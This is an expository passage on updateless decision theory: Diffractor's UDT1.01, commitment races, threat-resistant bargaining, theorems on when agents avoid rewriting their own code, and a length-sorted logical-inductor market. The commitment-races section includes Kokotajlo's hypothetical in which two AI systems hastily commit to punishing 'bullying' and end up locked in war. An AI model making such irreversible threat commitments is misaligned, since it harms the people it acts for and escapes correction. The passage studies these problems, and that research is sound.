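Diffractor's first version lacked the correction, which he found only when he derived the algorithm. An early commitment can itself have effects, and a past self may have expected the later self to overlook them. All the terms except the causal ones depend on influence measures. If the agent believes that its choices rarely have much influence on its past or on other branches, the causal terms will usually determine what it does.

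For retrocausal and acausal effects, the agent consults the most recent self that could still have committed to an action and had not yet seen what the action affects. Diffractor prefers the most recent one because it knows the most, and he considers four alternatives:

- A self in another branch may have beliefs that nobody can work out. For example, there is no fact about what the agent would believe if the digits of pi were different. That self is also not in the agent's past, so it could never have bound the agent.
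- A future self has beliefs that the agent doesn't have access to yet.
- A more recent past self already knows whether the event happened, so it no longer cares about influencing it. Still earlier selves would not have wanted the agent to reason that way.
- A more distant past self would rather wait and let a better-informed self make the commitment.

The agent weighs what its past selves wanted against everything else, so its promises are not absolute. Suppose an earlier self made a promise expecting it to save one life, and the agent later discovers that keeping it would lose a great many lives. The causal terms can then outweigh the others, and the agent breaks the promise. If it can find a way to keep the promise that loses less than one life, it does that instead. This flexibility is useful because the earlier self could not have listed every surprise in advance. An opponent who trusts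 only unconditional promises might still refuse to deal with such an agent, and the resulting loss would appear in the correction term.

How much evidence the agent should ignore also depends on what the predictor does. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. In one variant, Omega decides whether to reward the agent on heads by predicting what it would have done on tails after seeing the same practice tosses. The agent should then learn from them and pay only if the probability of tails is below 10/11. After ten tails in a row, the probability of another is 11/12, so it should refuse. In the other variant, Omega averages its prediction over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless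 of what it saw, as if the coin were fair. They would like agents to treat mathematical evidence in the same way, but they don't yet know how to define an observation when the evidence comes from the agent's own reasoning.

### Commitment races

When committing early gives an agent an advantage, agents can end up in a commitment race, in which each tries to bind itself first and may do so before it understands the consequences. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. An agent counts as committing first if the other agent learns of its commitment before making its own, even if it wasn't first by the clock.

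The commitment races problem concerns agents that care only about consequences, which threaten anyone who might give in and give in to credible threats themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think only briefly about bullying before resolving to punish it. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war over the difference. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

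Diffractor's five posts mention cases related to commitment races, though they never use that term. In one, a hacker looks for flaws in an AI's supposedly threat-resistant decision theory and extorts money from it.

Martín Soto argues that updatelessness does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose a driver in Chicken gets 1 for driving straight while the other swerves, 0 for swerving, and −10 in a crash. A driver who is initially 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 from committing to drive straight. An updateless driver with this prior commits, and two such drivers crash. A driver who watches the other and responds would avoid the crash, but anyone who knew this could force that driver to swerve.

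An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. Even thinking about an opponent's incentives can reveal something the agent would have done better not to act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory preceded Dai's work, objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn, but replied that it still has to decide which facts should affect its actions. That decision depends on its prior, and agents with different priors may make conflicting decisions.

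Before Diffractor published the sequence, Soto described Diffractor's results as promising, but noted that they assume an environment with little information that is harmful to learn. This assumption may fail in a world full of opponents who reward early commitment. The correction term in UDT1.01 also gives an agent a reason to stand by an early threat if its opponent reacts only to early commitments. Two agents could both have this reason, so the term accounts for the incentive to race to commit first but doesn't remove it.

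Diffractor has studied threats separately from UDT1.01. *Unifying Bargaining*, another of his sequences, compares several rules for dividing the gains from cooperation and looks for improvements. He has also proposed a rule called the ROSE value, which is meant to make threats unprofitable. He reports a theorem that the ROSE payoffs stay the same if each player is given a button that can destroy some of the other players' utility, however powerful the buttons are.

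The rule can give several answers for the same game, so players may still disagree on which to use. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over that choice, with less at stake in each round, but he has not proved that this works. The ROSE value also has an unresolved problem with conditional threats. He later found a different candidate that provably avoids the problem, though he said a lot of work remained. UDT1.01 does not include any of these bargaining rules.

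### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

Early commitments also give an agent a reason to edit its own code. Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would not want to do this, and sketch proofs for the two older versions of the theory.

The proof for UDT1.1 assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's utility depends on how it behaves and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it and has the same utility. An agent running UDT1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles the whole policy at the start, and no self ever has to trust another whose actions it can't predict.

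UDT1.0 is closer to what Demski and his co-authors want, and also closer to UDT1.01. Their first theorem about UDT1.0 adds the assumption that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its individual actions also looks at least as good. This rules out the trap of the two selves who both ask for 10 dollars, but it amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions are good. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

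Their second theorem about UDT1.0 replaces both assumptions with five others:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response in exactly one other situation and can't force further modifications.
- Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to do so while giving the new response anyway.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT1.0, though not which actions it will choose.
- The action that looks best in one situation on its own is still the best when the agent also chooses its best response in another situation, without modifying itself there.
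- The agent expects an action chosen by maximizing over pairs of responses to be worth at least as much as the best pair it could name, even before it knows what that action is.

It follows that the agent gains nothing by forcing a later response. The modification is worth no more than the best pair of responses, and the agent already expects its own rule to do as well as that pair.

Demski and his co-authors compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also consider the limits on self-modification severe, but suspect that some are unavoidable for an agent that learns, because it could never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The theorems do not cover UDT1.01 or any other agent that uses a logical inductor, and their extension to limited computing power is still a conjecture.

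A decision rule may be bad even if the agent using it has no wish to change it. As Cole Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), consistency can conflict with learning. An agent that sticks to its early beliefs may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

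## How can an early self have beliefs about questions it has never considered?

Under UDT1.01, an agent consults its past selves about how its actions affect its past and other branches, but those selves will have considered almost none of the situations it later meets. With two possible observations and two possible actions, thirty steps give more than two billion questions of the form "If I take action A in situation h, how does that change expected utility now?" No early self could write down all the answers, but it could still help if its beliefs were a procedure that takes a question and works out an answer from what it knew at the time. Diffractor calls this query mode. A logical inductor is the obvious candidate, but the standard version can't answer questions one at a time.

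### What a logical inductor does each day

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. A separate process slowly reveals theorems, and traders try to profit before the proofs arrive. Each trader is a program that plans its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the theorem had appeared. A logical inductor rules out this kind of unlimited profit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using these prices to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate, before anyone has a proof either way.

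The algorithm simulates the first n traders on day n and looks for prices at which their combined trades can earn almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Because the trades depend on the prices, this is a fixed-point problem. Suppose that together the traders buy 0.2 + 0.5q − p shares of one sentence and 0.9 − 0.5p − q shares of another, where p and q are the two prices and a negative number means selling. Trading stops only at p = 0.52 and q = 0.64, and the algorithm has to solve for both prices together. Demand also has to change continuously with the prices, because otherwise a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" could leave the market with no stable price.

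This design does not suit a past self that has to answer single questions. A trader betting on one sentence can look at the price of any other, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. The list of prices is also finite, because the traders on day n have time to name only polynomially many sentences. Any sentence they leave out gets a price of 0, even if its negation does too. For an infinite sequence of bits, the inductor would tend to have decent probabilities for the early bits and for simple patterns such as bits 10, 100 and 1,000, but its probabilities for other distant bits might be worthless.

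Garrabrant and colleagues wanted an explicit list because it separates what a reasoner already knows from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but with a long row of ones they have to count. Garrabrant and colleagues describe how to direct an inductor's effort at one particular sentence as an open problem.

Budgets are another problem, because the inductor treats money in a bet as lost until proven otherwise and scales down any trade that could take a trader over its budget. If a trader stood ready to bet on every sentence an agent might ask about, the inductor would have to add up all those bets before it could accept any of them.

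### Muggings that depend on arithmetic

Query mode also requires a limit on how long an early self may think before it answers. Diffractor explores this with counterlogical mugging, a version of counterfactual mugging in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Omega commits to the usual bet before it knows whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, with even replacing tails and odd replacing heads. It then tells you that the digit is even and asks for 10 dollars. The branch with the 100-dollar reward is logically impossible, but an early self that thought both answers equally likely would have valued a policy of paying at 45 dollars, as with the coin.

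If Omega told the same story about the third digit of pi, which is 4, most people would keep their money. The older discussion *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raises the worry that an agent with a fixed prior over mathematics must keep paying even when the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. But an agent that stops paying as soon as it can compute the digit earns less as it gets smarter. Someone who knows six digits of pi today would want to commit to paying when Omega asks about digits further along, even if they later memorize those digits.

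Extra knowledge can also prevent cooperation. A small agent may cooperate only if it can see that a powerful one will decide by quick, simple reasoning. If the powerful agent simulates the small one, it finds that the small one will defect, so it defects too. Both could have done better if the powerful agent had deferred to the simple beliefs of its early self. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related case, in which an agent knows a bit that a much more powerful predictor does not, and the agent's reward depends on what the predictor expects it to do. An agent that uses an ordinary logical inductor cannot act as if it did not know the bit.

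Diffractor proposes that an early self's thinking time should grow only linearly with the length of the question, since reading the question takes about that long anyway. The early self might get 12 seconds for the trillionth digit and 15 for the quadrillionth, which is far too little to compute either, so the agent pays. If Omega asks about the parity of the number 206,892,346 itself, the early self can see the answer from the last digit, so the agent refuses. Diffractor thinks a week would be a reasonable time to respond to a situation that takes a day to understand.

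The rule has the odd consequence that the agent's decision depends on how Omega phrases the question. Naming the billionth digit of pi in unary, as "the 1 + 1 + 1 + …th digit", would take about 32 years at one term per second. By then the early self could have computed the digit, so the agent keeps its money. In ordinary notation the same digit has a short name, and the agent pays. Diffractor likes this flexibility because a longer encoding can give the early self more time on a hard problem.

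A reader of the sequence objected that the decision should depend on whether Omega had already done the computation and whether it would really have paid, not on how difficult the computation is. Both do affect whether the agent should pay. Suppose Omega committed without knowing the digit with probability t, and otherwise chose a digit it already knew to be even. If the early self thinks an unknown digit is equally likely to be even or odd, paying is worth 45t − 10(1 − t) dollars on average, which is positive only if t is above 2/11. Distrust may also explain some of the reluctance to pay over the third digit, since hardly anyone would believe that Omega didn't know it.

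Even if Omega certainly didn't know the digit, whether the agent should pay depends on what its early self believed. If the early self gave the digit a probability r of being even, paying has an expected value of 100(1 − r) − 10r dollars, which is positive only if r is below 10/11. Because r depends on how long the early self could think, the agent still needs a rule for what that self knew.

A commenter on the older discussion doubted that the problem is well defined, because one branch is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about what would follow from a false statement that nobody has refuted yet, but they have not proved this. Query mode would rely on early beliefs of this kind.

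### The Hilbert Hotel market

Diffractor's first idea was to let a trader take any sentence as input and output a rule for betting on it. No computer could run such a market, because it would have to check infinitely many bets to enforce a budget and solve for infinitely many prices that all depend on one another.

His solution sorts the sentences by length. He borrows the image of Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms, and runs the market as follows:

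1. Every sentence of length n has a room on floor n, so each floor holds finitely many sentences.
2. Each day, a trader collects money from a bank on the ground floor and starts to climb.
3. On each floor it can bet on the sentences there. It can see only prices on that floor and lower ones, from the same day or earlier.
4. It leaves some of its remaining money on the floor for the next day and carries the rest up.
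5. When a proof arrives, the bank works out how many shares of that sentence the trader bought, and pays it on the ground floor the next day.

These rules break the infinite fixed-point problem into finite ones. A price on floor 3 on day 2 depends on at most six batches of prices, one for each of three floors on each of two days. The agent can solve these in order and ignore all higher floors. It can do this long afterwards to reconstruct what an early self would have believed about a sentence that nobody had considered at the time.

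A finite problem may still be slow to solve. With an alphabet of two symbols, floor 20 has about a million sentences, and their prices may all depend on one another. The linear limit applies to the time each trader spends on a sentence. Finding the prices can take far longer, so an agent with limited computing power might be unable to compute them.

The budgeting problem also becomes local, because a trader on any floor can spend only the money it brought up and the money it left there the day before. Suppose a trader starts with 10 dollars and makes these choices on the first day:

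| Floor | Dollars on arrival | Spent on shares | Left on the floor | Carried up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The trader has nothing left for longer sentences, and the market can compute this without examining any higher floor. Suppose the 3 dollars on floor 2 bought five shares in a sentence at 60 cents each, and a proof of that sentence then arrives. The next day, the trader collects 5 dollars from the bank and picks up the dollar it left on floor 1, so it has 6 dollars to use there. It has another dollar available on floor 2. The shares from floors 1 and 3 count as worthless until a proof shows otherwise.

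A trader can also send money down by buying shares in a long but obviously true sentence. If it spends 5 dollars on five such shares, the bank returns 5 dollars on the ground floor once it recognizes the sentence as true.

Sorting by length is only one way to organize the market. In general, Diffractor assigns every pair of a sentence and a day to a node in a partially ordered set, in which some nodes are above others and some pairs of nodes have no order. A trader betting on a sentence can see the prices at that sentence's node and at all nodes below it. Diffractor calls this a dependency structure and requires five conditions:

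- Every node has finitely many nodes below it, so the market has finitely many earlier problems to solve.
- Every node has another above it, so unspent money always has somewhere to go.
- Every node contains at least one sentence and only finitely many, so each fixed-point problem is finite.
- No price depends on a price from a later day.
- Each day has a lowest node, where the bank can pay traders and from which money can reach every other node.

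In the hotel, a node is a floor on a particular day. The nodes directly above it are the next floor on the same day and the same floor on the next day, which correspond to carrying money up and leaving it behind. Another structure could put sentences of lengths 1 to 20 in one batch, so that a trader betting on a sentence of length 10 could see the price of one of length 20.

Diffractor found three obstacles that these structures do not remove. He suspects that any way of giving early selves beliefs about later questions would run into them in some form, but he has no proof.

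### Trades that the hotel forbids

A standard logical inductor's present expectation of a quantity comes to match what it expects to expect later. Suppose a share in the agent's final utility costs 0.40 today, but the market expects its later price to be 0.60. A trader can buy the share now and arrange bets that bring in 0.60 today in return for handing over such a share later. The two positions cancel, and the trader keeps 0.20 whatever happens. Trades like this push the current price and the expected later price together.

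To make the trade, the trader has to look at the price of a statement about later expectations while it bets on the present one. The statement about later expectations is longer, so it sits on a higher floor, where the trader can't see it. Merging the lower floors would help only up to some finite height. Beyond that, an early self asked about a specific scenario might realize that things would probably go well, but its overall expectation would not reflect this.

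This limit undercuts Diffractor's argument that an agent would choose to become UDT1.01. He had derived a formula for how much running an algorithm in a given situation should change expected utility. If the agent's present estimate of that change differed from the formula's expected value, a trader could make a guaranteed profit, so the two had to agree. The agent would therefore want to run the algorithm that maximizes the formula, which is UDT1.01. But the trader would have to use late information to bet on present expected utility, and the hotel's rules don't allow that. The present estimate can then differ from the formula's expected value, and the agent may prefer another algorithm. Diffractor has not resolved this conflict. It also weakens his case for leaving decisions to later selves, because he assumed there that present estimates match expected later ones.

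Limits on traders also weaken consistency in other settings. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers traders who can combine at most k statements in one portfolio, so they enforce consistency only within small groups of related statements. Checking for violations within these groups takes polynomial time for a fixed k, while checking the consistency of all the probabilities together is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Dragonevskiy limits the size of portfolios over a fixed, finite set of statements, whereas Diffractor limits which prices traders can see, so the result is similar to Diffractor's problem but does not settle it.

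*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes another way to get an agent that doesn't want to rewrite itself. It extends Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's theorem about UDT1.0 to an agent that uses a logical inductor and learns the values of its actions over time. Under several assumptions about the world and the possible modifications, the expected advantage of self-modification, averaged over many rounds, falls to zero. The proof compares keeping the decision rule with changing it, using the inductor's prices from a single round, so it avoids the comparison between present and later expectations that causes the problem in the hotel example.

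But the result concerns whether an agent would stay with UDT1.0, and Diffractor needs a reason for an agent to adopt UDT1.01. The result is also only about the average advantage of self-modification. That average would still fall to zero if self-modification looked attractive only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but the agent could permanently replace its decision rule in any one of those rounds.

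### Claims that cost almost nothing

An agent also needs early estimates of how much its choices influence other situations. Logical inductors do not keep these estimates small enough to prevent permanent bad commitments, because a trader with very little money can move a price a long way.

Under the fixed-point rule, a trader that buys 0.9 − p shares of a sentence drives its price p to 0.9 if nobody else trades. A trader that buys a thousandth as many shares has the same effect, since its demand also reaches zero at 0.9. A trader with a fraction of a cent could therefore push prices to imply that each of a thousand situations has an influence of 0.03 on the start. The total would be 30, far above the limit of 1 in strong locally affine environments, and the trader would lose almost nothing if it was wrong.

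To fix this, Diffractor suggests an auction in which a trader would have to put down money to claim that a situation matters, and would get any refund only the next day. A trader with 10 dollars could then back at most 10 dollars' worth of claims at once. Diffractor has not worked out how to build such an auction into the market, but expects this to be "annoying" rather than impossible.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a working design for a simpler problem. For each decision, competing hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward. The one that promises the most determines the choice, pays the amount it promised, and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can promise more than its wealth. If one starts with 5 dollars and twice wins by promising 3 but receives only 1 each time, it is left with 1 dollar, apart from a small allowance, and can no longer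 make large promises. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) groups this method with logical induction as a model of reasoning with limited resources, and cites a proof that another auction-based learner has a market equilibrium that produces the best overall policy.

These auctions depend on rewards the agent actually receives. The agent receives no reward from an influence on a branch it is not in, so an auction for UDT1.01 would need another way to decide which bidder was right.

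### Money that never comes back in time

Very long sentences pose the remaining obstacle. If a trader finds no mispriced shares and keeps carrying all its money up, it loses the money for good. The bank can examine only finitely many floors, so it assumes the trader wasted the money higher up and refuses to lend it more.

The trader can avoid this by leaving some money on each floor, but then it has little for the highest ones. If it starts with 10 dollars and leaves half of what it has on every floor, it carries only about a thousandth of a cent beyond floor 20. However thinly it spreads its money, for any amount there is some floor beyond which it has less than that. A more patient trader could carry more money past that floor and set terrible prices there.

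Alternatively, the trader can climb to a chosen height, buy shares in a long, obviously true sentence, and wait for the bank to return its money. Suppose it climbs to floor 2^m on day m and gets its money back on day 2^m. Starting on day 2, it would next be active on days 4, 16 and 65,536. It could eventually enforce sensible prices on very high floors, but only on a tiny share of days.

Diffractor is almost certain that some traders can do well on both counts over a moderate range. For any constant c, he expects sentences up to length cn to have good prices on day n once n is large enough, and he thinks the same holds for any polynomial in n. He recalls having shown at least part of this but gives no proof. Beyond that range, reliable prices become rarer as traders try to enforce them on longer sentences.

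Other results also limit what such markets can achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to become confident in each theorem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic produce probabilities that no algorithm can compute, and that the most natural weaker version does too. Neither result establishes Diffractor's trade-off between distance and frequency.

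Diffractor concludes that an agent must expect its early selves to have worthless beliefs about very distant situations. The agent can tolerate this if its early selves also estimate that its distant choices have almost no influence on their own prospects, because it can then ignore those selves and consult a more recent one. But these estimates of influence are also prices on long sentences, and a trader with very little money could make them large.
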